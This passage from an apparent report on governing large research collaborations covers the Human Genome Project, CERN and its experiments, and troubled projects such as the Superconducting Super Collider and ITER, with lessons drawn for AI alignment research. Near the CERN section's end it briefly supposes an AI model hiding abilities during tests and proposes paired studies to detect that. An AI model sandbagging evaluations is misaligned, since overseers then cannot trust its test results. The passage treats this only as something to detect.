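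Collins responded by setting a new goal of a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome, first for 2001 and then moved up to spring 2000. He also sent most of NIH's sequencing money to three centers, at Baylor College of Medicine, Washington University in St. Louis and the Whitehead Institute. With the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, they became known as the G5 and did about 85 percent of the sequencing.

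The G5 directors spoke by telephone every Friday and agreed to show one another their work almost as they did it. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), who managed the project for its three main funders, write in *The Human Genome Project* that the calls were "somewhat prickly" at first, because the directors had been competing for the same money a few months earlier. They spent part of each call on one center's latest technical advance so that the others could copy it. Concentrating the work in five centers rather than 16 also reduced the number of relationships to maintain from 120 to 10.

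John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, recalled that "at first everyone did everything", but the centers soon hired specialists for each step of the work. Technicians took over much of the routine work from doctoral students, who found it tedious. The Washington University laboratory employed 200 people in shifts and ran 19 hours a day.

The project's output rose quickly, from less than 15 percent of the genome sequenced in February 1999 to a draft of about 90 percent by June 2000. According to Collins and colleagues, earlier attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and the project's plan required a tenfold increase within months. By January 2000 the centers were together reading 1,000 bases a second, as many as the best laboratories of the mid-1980s could read in a day.

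Costs also fell. The project had aimed to finish 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each, and by late 2002 it could finish about 1,400 million a year at about 9 cents each. At the lower price, 3 billion bases would cost about $270 million instead of $750 million.

Concentration does not fully explain this gain. The centers also bought hundreds of new automated sequencing machines, of the kind Celera was using, and stopped mapping to put everyone on sequencing. US funding rose by about 19 percent between 1998 and 2000. Large centers probably made better use of the machines, because they could keep them running day and night and spread the cost of software and specialists over more DNA. But no similar project bought the machines and stayed dispersed, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from having fewer centers.

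Lambright thinks NIH was right to use many centers while the method was uncertain and few once it was settled. The pilot phase supports this, since it gave NIH a way to tell when to switch and which centers to keep. But Collins might not have overcome resistance to the change without the threat from Celera.

### How the centers fitted their work together

The centers divided the genome by region. Each used a shared public index to list the stretches it planned to sequence, with known landmarks in the DNA as boundaries, so that no two would unknowingly sequence the same one. Centers were tempted to claim more than they could handle and keep others out. From 1997 they therefore limited each new claim to about three times the number of bases the claimant had released in the previous year, as Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) describe in *The Bermuda Triangle*.

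Toward the end of the project, eight scientists from the centers served as chromosome coordinators. They took final responsibility for whole chromosomes, including the roughly 27,000 joins between separately sequenced pieces, which otherwise might not have been assigned to anyone. Managers could also reassign a slow center's region to another center, but never had to.

All centers had to meet the same standard for finished sequence, at most one error in 10,000 bases, which allows up to 300,000 errors across 3 billion bases. The shared standard kept centers from appearing faster or cheaper by doing careless work, and made it fair to compare their costs. The rough draft fell short of the standard, but Collins still required the final version to meet it.

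To check that centers met the standard, managers picked sequence files at random and sent them to two other centers, which reassembled the raw data and compared the result with the original submission. The organizers hoped that the two checking centers would compete to find errors. The method depends on the raw data having one right answer that competent laboratories should reach.

### The Bermuda rules

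In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 genome researchers and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing. US policy then allowed scientists to keep data private for six months. Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran the Washington University center, proposed that large centers put every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases online, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. They had worked this way while sequencing a roundworm together, and they argued that it helped laboratories coordinate and find errors.

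Daily release was meant to prevent several problems. Laboratories could see what others had done and avoid repeating it. Large centers could not study the sequence privately before smaller ones saw it. A center that fell behind could not hide it, which one official called "punishment by public humiliation". Publication also made it harder to patent a stretch of DNA without knowing what it did, because a patent office would no longer consider the sequence new.

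Maynard Olson, who led the genome center at the University of Washington, disliked the idea of releasing data within 24 hours so much that he boycotted the meeting. He said that a laboratory needed more time than that to find out whether its machine was running properly. Venter objected to imposing the rule on every laboratory. Supporters replied that centers would label the early data as unfinished and that people would use it at their own risk. Compliance was uneven, and in 1997 some centers were still releasing data only every three months.

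Funders did much to spread the rapid-release rules. NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, and both wrote rapid release into their grants. NIH could only discourage patents, since US law lets universities patent inventions made with federal money. Other countries had policies that conflicted with rapid release. Germany's research ministry had promised companies access to its genome program's data a few months before everyone else. In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's genome research, warned the ministry that a program with such restrictions was not part of the Human Genome Project. The leading German sequencer also threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks. By 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy.

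In 1998 Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leader of Japanese genome research, received a similar letter. Japan's science agency never wrote a new policy but let its researchers comply. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that there was much less agreement on the rules than official accounts of a unanimous vote suggest. Governments yielded partly because their scientists badly wanted to stay in the project. A consortium that members could leave without losing much would have less power to enforce a similar rule.

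### Leaders, rivals and the truce

Watson's fame had won over skeptical scientists and members of Congress, but his office existed only by administrative order, so he depended on the goodwill of the NIH director. Bernadine Healy, the director in 1991, supported patenting the gene fragments that Venter was finding at NIH. Watson called the patenting plan "sheer lunacy" at a congressional hearing. In April 1992 Healy backed an inquiry into Watson's shares in biotechnology companies, and he resigned.

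Before Collins took the job, he asked Healy for his own laboratory and for the genome center to become a full NIH institute, which a later NIH director could not simply abolish. A founder can learn from this that a project needs legal protection from its host organization as well as a respected director, and that a candidate for director is best placed to bargain for that protection before accepting the post.

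Accounts of how Collins led differ. Collins and colleagues describe decisions as "bottom-up", with advice from hundreds of scientists. Lambright reports that Collins took some center directors "to the woodshed" when they resisted his oversight, and that the biologist Sydney Brenner likened the reorganized project to "Stalinist Russia". Both accounts may be right. Collins consulted widely about the science and needed the center directors to accept the accelerated schedule, but he also controlled their grants, and NIH phased out centers that fell behind.

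He had no such control over his partners. When the Department of Energy considered working with Celera on its three chromosomes, NIH could only object. The Wellcome Trust took the matter to the British science minister, who spoke to President Clinton's science adviser, and the department dropped the idea.

Talks between Collins and Celera about merging their data failed in December 1999. Celera wanted exclusive rights to distribute the merged data commercially for up to five years, and Collins would accept no more than one. He followed up with a confidential letter, which the Wellcome Trust gave to the press, embarrassing him. Celera could use everything the public centers released each day, but the centers could not use Celera's data.

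Clinton told his adviser to make the two sides cooperate, and Collins separately asked Patrinos to help. Patrinos held a series of meetings with Collins and Venter, who announced their drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000. Neither genome was complete, so the two sides negotiated what would count as finishing. They settled who got credit for it but not their disagreement over access to data. A plan to publish together collapsed that December, and the papers appeared separately in February 2001.

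### Credit and the groups left out

The public project published its draft in *Nature* under the name of the International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium, which spared the centers a public argument over whose name mattered most. However, *The Human Genome Consortium paper* (Weitzman, 2001), a news report on the publication, cited the *Nature* paper as Lander et al., after Eric Lander, the director of the Whitehead center and the first person on the author list. Consortium authorship can still give one person most of the visibility.

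Daily release made credit harder to protect, because outsiders could analyze a center's data and publish before the people who produced it did. From 1998 to 2003 the project's leaders repeatedly revised their guidance on how to use the data in a way that was fair to the producers. Early on, some center heads also worried about junior researchers, whose careers depended on publishing analyses.

The medical geneticists, who had been mapping human genes since the 1970s, lost the most. They usually started from a disease and worked outward along the DNA. García-Sancho, Leng and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Genome Project as a Singular Episode*, describe how funders increasingly separated the large centers that produced sequence from the other laboratories that were supposed to use it. The first issue of the journal *Genomics*, in 1987, was full of work by human and medical geneticists. Only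 one of its contributors, Victor McKusick, was an author of either genome paper in 2001. He was an author of the paper from Celera, a company with which some medical geneticists had allied.

Many people change topics or retire within fourteen years, so these author lists exaggerate the exclusion. The loss may still have mattered for medicine. García-Sancho and colleagues suggest that the slow progress from sequence data to treatments may partly reflect the belief that genomics was quite separate from earlier genetics. Smaller sequencing groups were also angry when Collins moved the money to the G5. Most stayed after private meetings with him, largely because they feared having to buy access to the genome from Celera.

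### What Celera's restrictions cost

The rivalry also produced some of the best evidence on whether restricting data slows research. Celera restricted access to the genes it had sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again, up to two years later. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared later research and products for these genes with those for genes that had been public from the start.

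Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 percent compared with similar public genes. Having to negotiate a license might have put researchers off, although Williams notes that an owner also has a reason to want its property used. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers who had begun work on other genes did not come back.

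The comparison is fair only if the two groups of genes were equally promising. Geneticists had already hunted for many disease genes before Celera existed, so the genes left for Celera may have been less interesting on average and would then have attracted less research anyway. The projects' different methods reduce this concern, since assembling random fragments by computer does not target the most valuable genes first, but they do not remove it.

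The estimate may also overstate the loss to science as a whole. Biologists who avoided Celera's genes probably worked on others, so papers on those genes would have made up for some of the missing ones. Williams also estimates what would have happened if Celera's genes had been public from the beginning, not if Celera had never existed, in which case the public project might have sequenced them later. The study is good evidence that even short restrictions can discourage work on particular data, but it does not show whether the race with Celera did more good than harm.

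### Ethics, law and social research

Watson reserved 3 percent of his budget, later 5 percent, for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of the genome. Three to 5 percent of the two US agencies' total spending through 2002 is $100 million to $170 million. This work involved lawyers, ethicists and social scientists, and reached further beyond biology than any other part of the project. Collins and colleagues credit it with helping more than 40 US states pass laws against genetic discrimination, many based on model language from the research, and with training more than 3,000 judges in genetics.

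Critics have objected that the program stayed apart from the project's own decisions. Its best-known results do concern how courts and legislatures should handle genetic information rather than how the centers should work. Other people made the main decisions. At Bermuda, participants debated the legal and social questions of patents and public access, but Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the people invited as mappers, sequencers, computing experts and administrators. The separation had one advantage, since researchers outside the chain of command are freer to study a project's harms, though the program's researchers still depended on the project for money.

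*Lessons Learned as President of the Institute for Systems Biology (2000–2018)* reports that the project brought computer scientists and engineers into biology in large numbers for the first time. The centers needed their software to assemble a genome, so they had to work closely with them. The centers did not need ethics research to finish a chromosome. If an alignment program wants cognitive scientists to influence how engineers train models, it will have to make some step of the training depend on their work. Reserving a share of the budget for them would not be enough.

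### A known method and a countable product

The project was unusually easy to manage once the sequencing began. Chemists had worked out the basic method in the 1970s, so the challenge was to make it faster and cheaper. Managers could divide the genome into regions and have them sequenced in any order. They could count the bases each center finished and measure their cost and accuracy, and everyone could see how much remained. The target they had chosen was also reachable because it covered only the parts of the genome that contain genes.

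Most of the project's management tools depend on these features. NIH could phase out slow centers because output was a fair measure of their worth. Output is not a fair measure in exploratory work, so comparing costs and concentrating money in five centers would both be risky there. Cross-checking would also be less conclusive, because two careful groups can disagree about whether a test of an AI model measures deception at all.

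Even the Human Genome Project misjudged shotgun sequencing. NIH's reviewers turned the method down in 1994, and most of the researchers at the Bermuda meeting criticized it when a colleague proposed using it for the human genome. That colleague suspected that the large centers did not want to disrupt their laboratories. Venter could show that the method worked on a bacterium only because he had funding from outside NIH. In alignment research, it is much harder to show that a disputed method works, so a program that controlled nearly all the funding could shut out a good idea for much longer.

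Some alignment work does resemble sequencing, such as running an agreed set of tests on hundreds of AI models. The sequencing centers' methods could transfer to this work almost unchanged. Laboratories could divide the models among themselves, with each claiming no more models than it had recently finished testing, and rerun a random sample of one another's tests. They could also publish their results quickly, except where a result would show people how to misuse a model.

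## Case history: CERN and its experiments

CERN, near Geneva, has operated since 1954. Unlike the Human Genome Project, which ended when its centers finished the sequence, it has no set end point, so its rules have had to keep working through many changes of leaders, members and machines. People use the name "CERN" for both the laboratory and the collaborations that run experiments there. Governments own and fund the laboratory, whose staff build and run accelerators that collide particles. The experiments that record the collisions belong to self-governing collaborations such as ATLAS and CMS, each with thousands of researchers employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. Anyone who wants a "CERN for AI" has to decide which kind of organization to copy.

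### The laboratory and its member states

European governments created CERN by treaty. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote on a Council, to which it may send up to two delegates. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and approving the budget needs two thirds of them. Appointing a director-general or approving a major new program needs two thirds of all members, and admitting a new state needs unanimity.

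Every three years the Council sets each member state's share of the budget from its average national income over the latest three years on record, and it can cap a large share or reduce a poor country's. In 2022 Germany, the United Kingdom and France paid about 48 percent of the total but held 3 of the 23 votes, so the other 20 states could have outvoted them on the budget. In practice the Council aims for near unanimity, presumably because members don't want to lose a country that pays a fifth of the budget.

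The treaty also discourages free riding. A state that joins late must pay toward existing equipment, which reduces what the other members owe, so a government gains little by waiting for others to take the risk. A state loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current year and the year before. States can stay out of some programs and pay only for those they join, but the Council may set a minimum period of participation.

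The director-general runs the laboratory and attends Council meetings but cannot vote. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government, and only a vote of two thirds of all member states can dismiss the director-general. James Watson had no such protection when he fell out with the director of NIH over the genome project. CERN's treaty also bars military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

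CERN has only about 2,500 staff, mostly engineers and technicians, while more than 11,000 scientists used its facilities in 2021. Almost 1,800 of those scientists came from the United States. The United States is not a member and cannot vote, but in 1997 it agreed to put $531 million into the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometer ring that is CERN's main accelerator.

### How a collaboration forms and decides

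Physicists form a collaboration before they have the money for an experiment. In *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments*, Wells (2024) describes how CERN decides which experiments to approve, but CERN does not run the experiments itself. A committee of independent experts reviews each group's proposed detector as the plan develops from an expression of interest into a full technical design. For the LHC, the committee received four proposals for general-purpose detectors. Two of the groups merged in 1992 to become ATLAS, and another became CMS. After the committee's review, CERN's Research Board weighs the cost and the demands on the laboratory, and the Council gives final approval through its five-year plan.

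Member states' contributions to CERN pay for most of the accelerators, while the collaborating institutes and their national funders pay for the detectors. Institutes mostly contribute in kind, by building a piece of the detector and delivering it. They may also pay cash into a common fund, which buys shared infrastructure. Governments like this arrangement because most of the money stays with their own universities. But a manager in Geneva cannot move money from an institute that is ahead to one that is behind.

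The partners record their promises in memoranda of understanding. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002) covers running costs and is explicitly not legally binding. Institutes share the common costs in proportion to their number of authors with doctorates. An institute that supplied a component keeps it working with its own money and people, and CERN pays for general services. Funding agencies meet twice a year to approve the costs, after a separate group reviews the estimates. If the agencies cannot agree, the previous arrangement continues, so a deadlock does not stop the experiment. An agency that wants to withdraw must give 18 months' notice and negotiate compensation.

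The CMS constitution (2015) gives the final say to a Collaboration Board of member institutions. To get its own vote, an institution must pay the share of the running costs for at least three physicists, and smaller institutions in the same country can share a vote. An institution with a hundred physicists still has only one vote. The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, members set a time for a decision and circulate the arguments in writing, and the board decides at a later meeting, usually by simple majority. Expelling an institution takes two thirds of the votes cast.

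The board elects a spokesperson by secret ballot for a two-year term, from candidates CERN has accepted. The spokesperson nominates most of the senior managers, but the board must approve them. The board's chair should normally come from an institution other than CERN, should hold no other important post in CMS and cannot be re-elected.

ATLAS also elects its spokesperson for two years, renewable once, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. But it began to rotate its leaders only after it had built the detector. ATLAS's list of office holders shows Peter Jenni from 1992 to early 2009, followed by four people who each served four years. A construction project may need a leader who remembers why engineers made a choice ten years earlier, and this matters less once the detector is running. The elections also favor insiders. Stéphane Willocq, who took over in March 2025, had been a member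 since 2004 and deputy spokesperson under the previous leader (ATLAS 2025).

ATLAS has more than 5,500 members at over 170 institutions, but its scientists usually work in small groups and choose the topics that interest them. Every physicist in the collaboration can use the data, but the collaboration controls which results they release. At CMS, the physics coordinators must approve a result, a review committee follows each analysis, and a publications committee oversees the paper. Members may not independently publish results from CMS data that the collaboration has not yet published. Anyone who disagrees with a paper can decline to sign it.

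### Persuasion and the shared detector

A spokesperson can rarely order researchers to do anything, because they are paid by their home institutes. If a member of CMS seriously breaks the rules, the spokesperson tells that person's group leader, who is expected to act, and takes the matter to the board if nothing happens.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed experiments at CERN from the late 1980s, and in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she compared them with molecular biology laboratories. The biologists mostly had their own projects, under a laboratory head who could settle disputes. The physicists depended on so many kinds of expertise that no one could judge the whole experiment. They reached decisions through long rounds of meetings and reports, in which people gained influence by knowing a part of the detector well. Knorr Cetina called this way of working communitarian.

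Max Boisot, Markus Nordberg and colleagues reached a similar view of ATLAS in *Collisions and Collaboration* (2011). They describe the detector as a boundary object, meaning something that specialists can work on together even though they understand it differently. A magnet engineer and a programmer don't need a shared vocabulary if they are fitting their work to the same machine. They can also check its dimensions to settle disputes that would otherwise go to a manager, such as whether a cable fits through a gap. Nordberg managed ATLAS's resources, so the book is partly an insider's account, and insiders may notice pressure less than newcomers do.

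The detector also makes it hard for an institute to leave the collaboration. An institute that has spent ten years building one layer cannot use that layer anywhere else, and it loses access to new data if it leaves. Its partners lose the people who know how to repair the layer. Both sides therefore have good reason to keep negotiating until they reach a compromise, even though the memorandum is not legally binding.

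Members do face some pressure. Funding agencies control the money, reviewers can delay an analysis, and a CMS team leader can remove a member's right to sign papers. Consensus also tends to favor people with seniority and time for meetings. In a survey reported in *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025), 81 percent of early-career physicists felt heard in their local group, but only 54 percent in their collaboration. CMS suggested that an earlier survey should have asked whether members see appointments as fair or as "biased towards the vocal or the well-known".

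### Three thousand authors

ATLAS and CMS each list all their qualified members, about 3,000 people, on every physics paper, in alphabetical order rather than by contribution. Under the current rules in CMS's *Authorship*, a new member qualifies after a year in the collaboration and six months of service work (four months for anyone who registered after July 1, 2025). Service work keeps the experiment running and includes control-room shifts and detector calibration. ATLAS set up a similar system after institutes worried that members would not share this work fairly, according to ATLAS e-News' *Operation tasks in ATLAS* (2008).

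The author list also determines what each institute pays. In slides for new members, CMS (2015) put the common running costs at about 15 million Swiss francs a year. If 1,500 authors had doctorates, an institute would pay about 10,000 francs a year for each one, so institutes have little reason to add people who do no work. Colleagues can count shifts even when they cannot measure anyone's part in a discovery, which eases the shirking problem that Holmstrom analyzed. But counting shifts rewards time spent, not necessarily good work.

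ATLAS (2020) defended its author list in a reply to a European working group on recognition. A result depends on a long chain of people who build, calibrate and program before anyone analyzes the data, so ATLAS considers all its members equal shareholders. In 2019 it considered letting small groups publish technical papers under their own names, using simulated data. The review group advised against it because members might neglect tedious calibration to write quick papers, and they would quarrel over who could sign.

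This leaves a hiring committee with nearly the same publication list for everyone. The particle physics commission of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics concluded in its *Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)* (2008) that assessments could no longer rest mainly on publication lists. Physicists instead rely on reference letters, the posts a person has held and the talks they have given. Letter writers can consult internal notes, which record who did each analysis, and a database of appointments. ATLAS ranks candidates for conference talks partly by their technical work and gives no talks to members who have done too little of it.

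Outsiders cannot use most of this information. ATLAS opposes publishing its internal notes because that would give analysts more credit than the people who keep the detector working. It acknowledges that an outside referee may not know what running one of its working groups involves, and that employers outside universities may not ask for letters. About 1,200 of its members are doctoral students, many of whom will need jobs elsewhere.

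The evidence that the system harms careers is mostly opinions and the collaborations' own admissions. CMS called the findings of a European survey on recognition "concerning though not surprising to many". ATLAS acknowledged that its reviews can outlast a student's or postdoc's contract, and that slow approval of unfamiliar methods may discourage people from trying them. It also finds it hard to credit people whose design is rejected in favor of a competing one. This last problem matters for alignment, where many groups will work on ideas that fail.

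These admissions are credible because ATLAS had no reason to exaggerate its faults. But measuring the harm would require comparing similar physicists in large and small collaborations, including those who left the field. The people who hire these physicists have often worked in such collaborations and know how to interpret the letters. A new field would lack this advantage, since a university computer science department would not know how to read the letters for an applicant from a 500-author alignment project.

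### Two experiments and the Higgs boson

ATLAS and CMS study the same kinds of collision with different instruments, so each can check the other's results. ATLAS measures the energy of photons, or particles of light, in liquid argon, while CMS uses crystals, so a fault in the crystals cannot affect the argon.

Both were looking for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964 as part of their explanation of how other elementary particles get mass. It breaks up almost instantly, sometimes into two photons. Physicists calculate a combined mass for each pair of photons, plot how many pairs they find at each mass, and look for a bump above the smooth background that other processes produce.

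An analyst who sees a small bump in the data may adjust the rules for selecting collisions, perhaps without realizing it, until the bump grows. Blind analysis prevents this by having physicists fix the rules, using simulations and data from outside the region of interest, before they look inside it. CMS worked this way on its 2012 data, and ATLAS chose its selection rules largely using simulations. The two collaborations also avoided discussing their results with each other.

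On July 4, 2012, the spokespersons of CMS and ATLAS, Joe Incandela and Fabiola Gianotti, presented their results at CERN. Both experiments had found a new particle about 130 times as heavy as a proton, and their estimates of its mass differed by less than 1 percent. Each result had a significance of about five sigma, meaning the background alone would produce a bump that large about once in 3.5 million tries. "I think we have it," said Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general. Raynaud (2017), in *Collaborative Networks in Particle Physics*, counts 2,898 physicists in ATLAS and 2,932 in CMS, but the 2013 Nobel Prize went to two theorists, Peter Higgs and François Englert.

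The five-sigma figure accounts only for chance, while the second experiment also guards against mistakes. If each collaboration had a 5 percent chance of making an undetected error that created a false bump, and the errors were independent, both would make one only 0.25 percent of the time. The two bumps would also have to appear at the same mass. But the experiments shared a collider, much of the theory and some simulation software, and an error in any of these could have misled both.

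Agreement between two experiments is also weak evidence when both have little data. In December 2015 both collaborations saw a modest excess of photon pairs at about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it, but it disappeared in 2016 when more data arrived. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, because neither excess had reached five sigma, the threshold physicists had agreed on in advance. Alignment researchers have no comparable rule for deciding when a model is safe.

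### An accident, a war and the next machine

On September 19, 2008, nine days after the LHC's first beam, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Helium burst out and damaged a long stretch of the tunnel. Engineers had to remove 53 magnets, and the collider stayed shut for 14 months. CERN then ran it at reduced energy, and the Higgs discovery came from collisions at little more than half the design energy. Every experiment lost the same year, including those whose detectors were ready. A program that relies on one machine concentrates its risk in this way. The collaborations still held together because no other machine could do what the LHC could.

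Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the limits of the collaborations' self-government. They disagreed over how to list Russian institutes on their papers, and for about a year they held finished work back from journals. They eventually agreed to omit the institutes' names and list their authors as affiliated with an institute covered by an agreement with CERN.

In December 2023 the CERN Council decided not to renew Russia's cooperation agreement, which expired on November 30, 2024, and about 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost their place at CERN. The boards of ATLAS and CMS had not voted to expel those institutes, but under the CMS memorandum, agreements between CERN and a government take precedence over the collaboration's own arrangements. Researchers at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, could continue because it had a separate agreement.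 An alignment consortium whose members include rival powers should expect similar pressure, and could decide beforehand what happens to people, data and unfinished papers when a government leaves.

CERN's largest open decision is whether to build the Future Circular Collider, a successor to the LHC that would be about 91 kilometers around. CERN shut down the LHC in 2026 for a long upgrade, after which it should run until around 2040. In October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost of the new collider at about €16 billion, roughly ten times CERN's annual budget, and expected difficult negotiations. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reported that the science was settled but the funding was not. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, also found the scientific case clear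 and construction far from guaranteed. The US Congress had earlier canceled a rival collider.

The project is harder than the Council's voting rules make it look. Seventeen of the 25 member states could approve it, but if Germany stayed out, as the treaty allows for individual programs, the other members' shares of the cost would rise by about a quarter. Giving each state one vote protects small countries from domination, but it does not oblige large countries to fund a program.

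### What depends on an indivisible machine and open results

Physicists accept slow decisions, service work and anonymous authorship partly because they need the same accelerator. Most alignment groups have no such shared need. A shared computing cluster would save them money, but it would not keep them working together as a detector does, because they could rent chips elsewhere.

Access to a powerful AI model owned by a single company would be harder to replace. But the company could withdraw that access, and the researchers would have contributed nothing to the model that they could use to bargain. ATLAS's institutes have a real say because each supplies something the others need. A consortium could do something similar by making each member responsible for a tool or dataset that everyone uses, although tools and datasets are easier to copy than a 7,000-tonne detector.

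Self-government depends just as much on open results. Thousands of physicists can review each other's work because Higgs bosons have no military use and little commercial value, and the LHC experiments have committed to releasing their data. Some alignment results would reveal a company's trade secrets or show people how to get around a model's safeguards. If only 20 of 170 institutions could see the evidence, the other 150 would have to rely on those 20 institutions' judgment when they voted. An effort that handled such material would need to leave some decisions to a smaller body with access, which would make it less self-governing than the CERN collaborations.

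Paired experiments need neither condition. A funder could ask two groups whether the same AI model hides abilities during tests, require them to use different methods, and have both write down their criteria before they see their results. Neither group would see the other's findings until both had finished. This would cost about twice as much as funding one group, and the funder would have to choose groups that do not share untested assumptions.

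## Case histories: big projects that failed or were reorganized

The genome project and CERN are famous because they worked, so founders also need to study large projects that went badly. The US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is many years late. The Human Brain Project replaced its leaders after hundreds of neuroscientists criticized it. LIGO, a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves, nearly lost its funding two decades before its first detection. These projects are also not a random sample, because historians rarely write about proposals that committees rejected. But troubled projects leave good records, since governments order reviews of them.

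### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Reagan administration launched the Super Collider to restore American leadership in particle physics. Its ring was to be 87 kilometers around, more than three times the length of the LHC's, and its collisions nearly three times as energetic. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) traces much of the project's later trouble to the aim of restoring leadership. CERN could put a powerful collider in a tunnel it was already digging, so an American machine had to be far bigger to be clearly ahead. In late 1989 Wolfgang Panofsky, founder of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested cutting the energy by an eighth to save hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel unanimously chose to keep the full energy.

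Many physicists wanted to build the collider at or near Fermilab, a laboratory outside Chicago with experienced accelerator builders. But the project would cost more than $5 billion and create over 2,000 jobs, which made it too large to give to one state without a competition. The Department of Energy received 43 bids and picked Waxahachie, near Dallas, according to Physics Today's *Tunnel Visions*, a review of a book on the project. The department estimated the extra cost of a new site at between $495 million and $1.03 billion, but left out the value of Fermilab's staff. Riordan and his coauthors on the book estimate about $2 billion, including the cost of assembling a new staff.

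Staffing was difficult. Several leaders of the group that had designed the collider went back to their tenured jobs instead of moving to Texas. To get engineers quickly, the laboratory partnered with contractors who recruited from the shrinking defense industry. These engineers expected a formal system for tracking costs and schedules, which the project lacked, and they managed work very differently from physicists. At the LHC, by contrast, engineers ultimately reported to physicists, who would use the machine and could judge which compromises were acceptable.

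The first clear sign of trouble at the Superconducting Super Collider came in late 1989, when the project turned out to need roughly $2 billion more to make sure the collider would reach its intended collision rate. In 1990 the secretary of energy responded by putting a defense-industry manager into the laboratory's leadership to take control from the physicists. That manager and a new project manager from the Stanford laboratory did not get a cost-and-schedule system running until 1992. By then many members of Congress regarded the project as out of control. The final cost estimates passed $10 billion.

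Congress had also expected other countries to contribute, but the US government had presented the collider as a way to beat foreign competitors, so it could offer them only a junior role. In early 1993 the new secretary of energy drafted a letter in which President Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that the letter might suggest Clinton cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it. Riordan found the memos in 2014 and concluded that the project was too large for one country to lead alone.

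Other historians, including Daniel Kevles, put more weight on federal politics. The Cold War had ended, the economy was weak and Congress wanted to cut the deficit. Reagan's officials had promised that the collider would not take money from other programs, but Congress made it compete with energy and water projects for funding every year. Congress usually gave it less than the amount requested, which delayed construction and raised the cost further. Physicists in other fields complained publicly that it was crowding out their work.

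Two comparisons support this view. The LHC also had early problems and cost overruns, as Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb acknowledge. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but CERN's Council dealt with the problem privately and the project continued. The space station was more expensive than the Superconducting Super Collider and also had overruns, yet in June 1993 the House of Representatives saved it by a single vote. The next day the House voted by a wide margin to cancel the Super Collider, and Congress ended the project that October.

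Overruns were therefore only part of why the collider was cancelled. Poor management also gave its opponents an argument, which they could use at each annual vote. Riordan thinks a smaller machine at Fermilab would probably have survived, which is plausible but impossible to test. CERN had firm commitments from more than 20 nations before its Council approved the LHC. A founder can also secure firm commitments before starting, even without being able to predict the next recession.

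### ITER

ITER is meant to show that a fusion reactor can produce much more heat than it takes in. Motojima (2013), then its director-general, gave the target as 500 megawatts, ten times the heating power supplied, in *Status Report of the ITER Project*. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each.

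Members supply most of this in kind. Each member's domestic agency hires companies at home to make its share of the parts and ships them to France. The central ITER Organization designs the machine, checks the parts and assembles them. Every member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the negotiators split even single systems between members. Europe and South Korea make sections of the same vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the hot fuel, and Europe and Japan make the same kind of magnet.

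This arrangement creates more pairs of organizations whose work has to fit together. When an ordinary builder buys two parts from two companies, three organizations have to agree, which makes three pairs. At ITER, the same two parts may involve the central organization, two domestic agencies and two companies, which makes ten pairs. The agencies also answer to different governments, with their own budgets and purchasing rules.

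In-kind supply also means that one member may have to pay for a change that benefits another. Suppose altering a magnet would cost Japan €2 million and save Europe a €10 million change to the vessel. The project would gain €8 million, but Japan would lose €2 million. A director with a common budget could pay for the alteration. ITER's director would have had to persuade Japan to pay, or the members to renegotiate. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, a commentary on the project, describes an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the central organization, the members and their suppliers, which had cost tens of millions of euros.

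The director had little power even inside the central organization. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and also acted as that member's official representative. A deputy might therefore have to choose between the project's interests and those of their own government.

The delays and rising costs were visible by 2010, when the target date for first plasma, the machine's first operation, had slipped from 2016 to 2019. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the estimated cost of the American share had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006. The Department of Energy could not set a firm budget for that share, partly because the international schedule, which depended on every member's progress, was unreliable.

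The ITER agreement requires an outside management assessment every two years. William Madia, who had directed two US national laboratories, led the 2013 review. His team called ITER's leadership "weak" and lacking in urgency, and its decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented" (Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*). It wanted the members to choose a new director-general faster. Consultants for the European Parliament were just as harsh about Europe's domestic agency, which they thought had not been ready to operate when it became independent in 2007 (Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013)).

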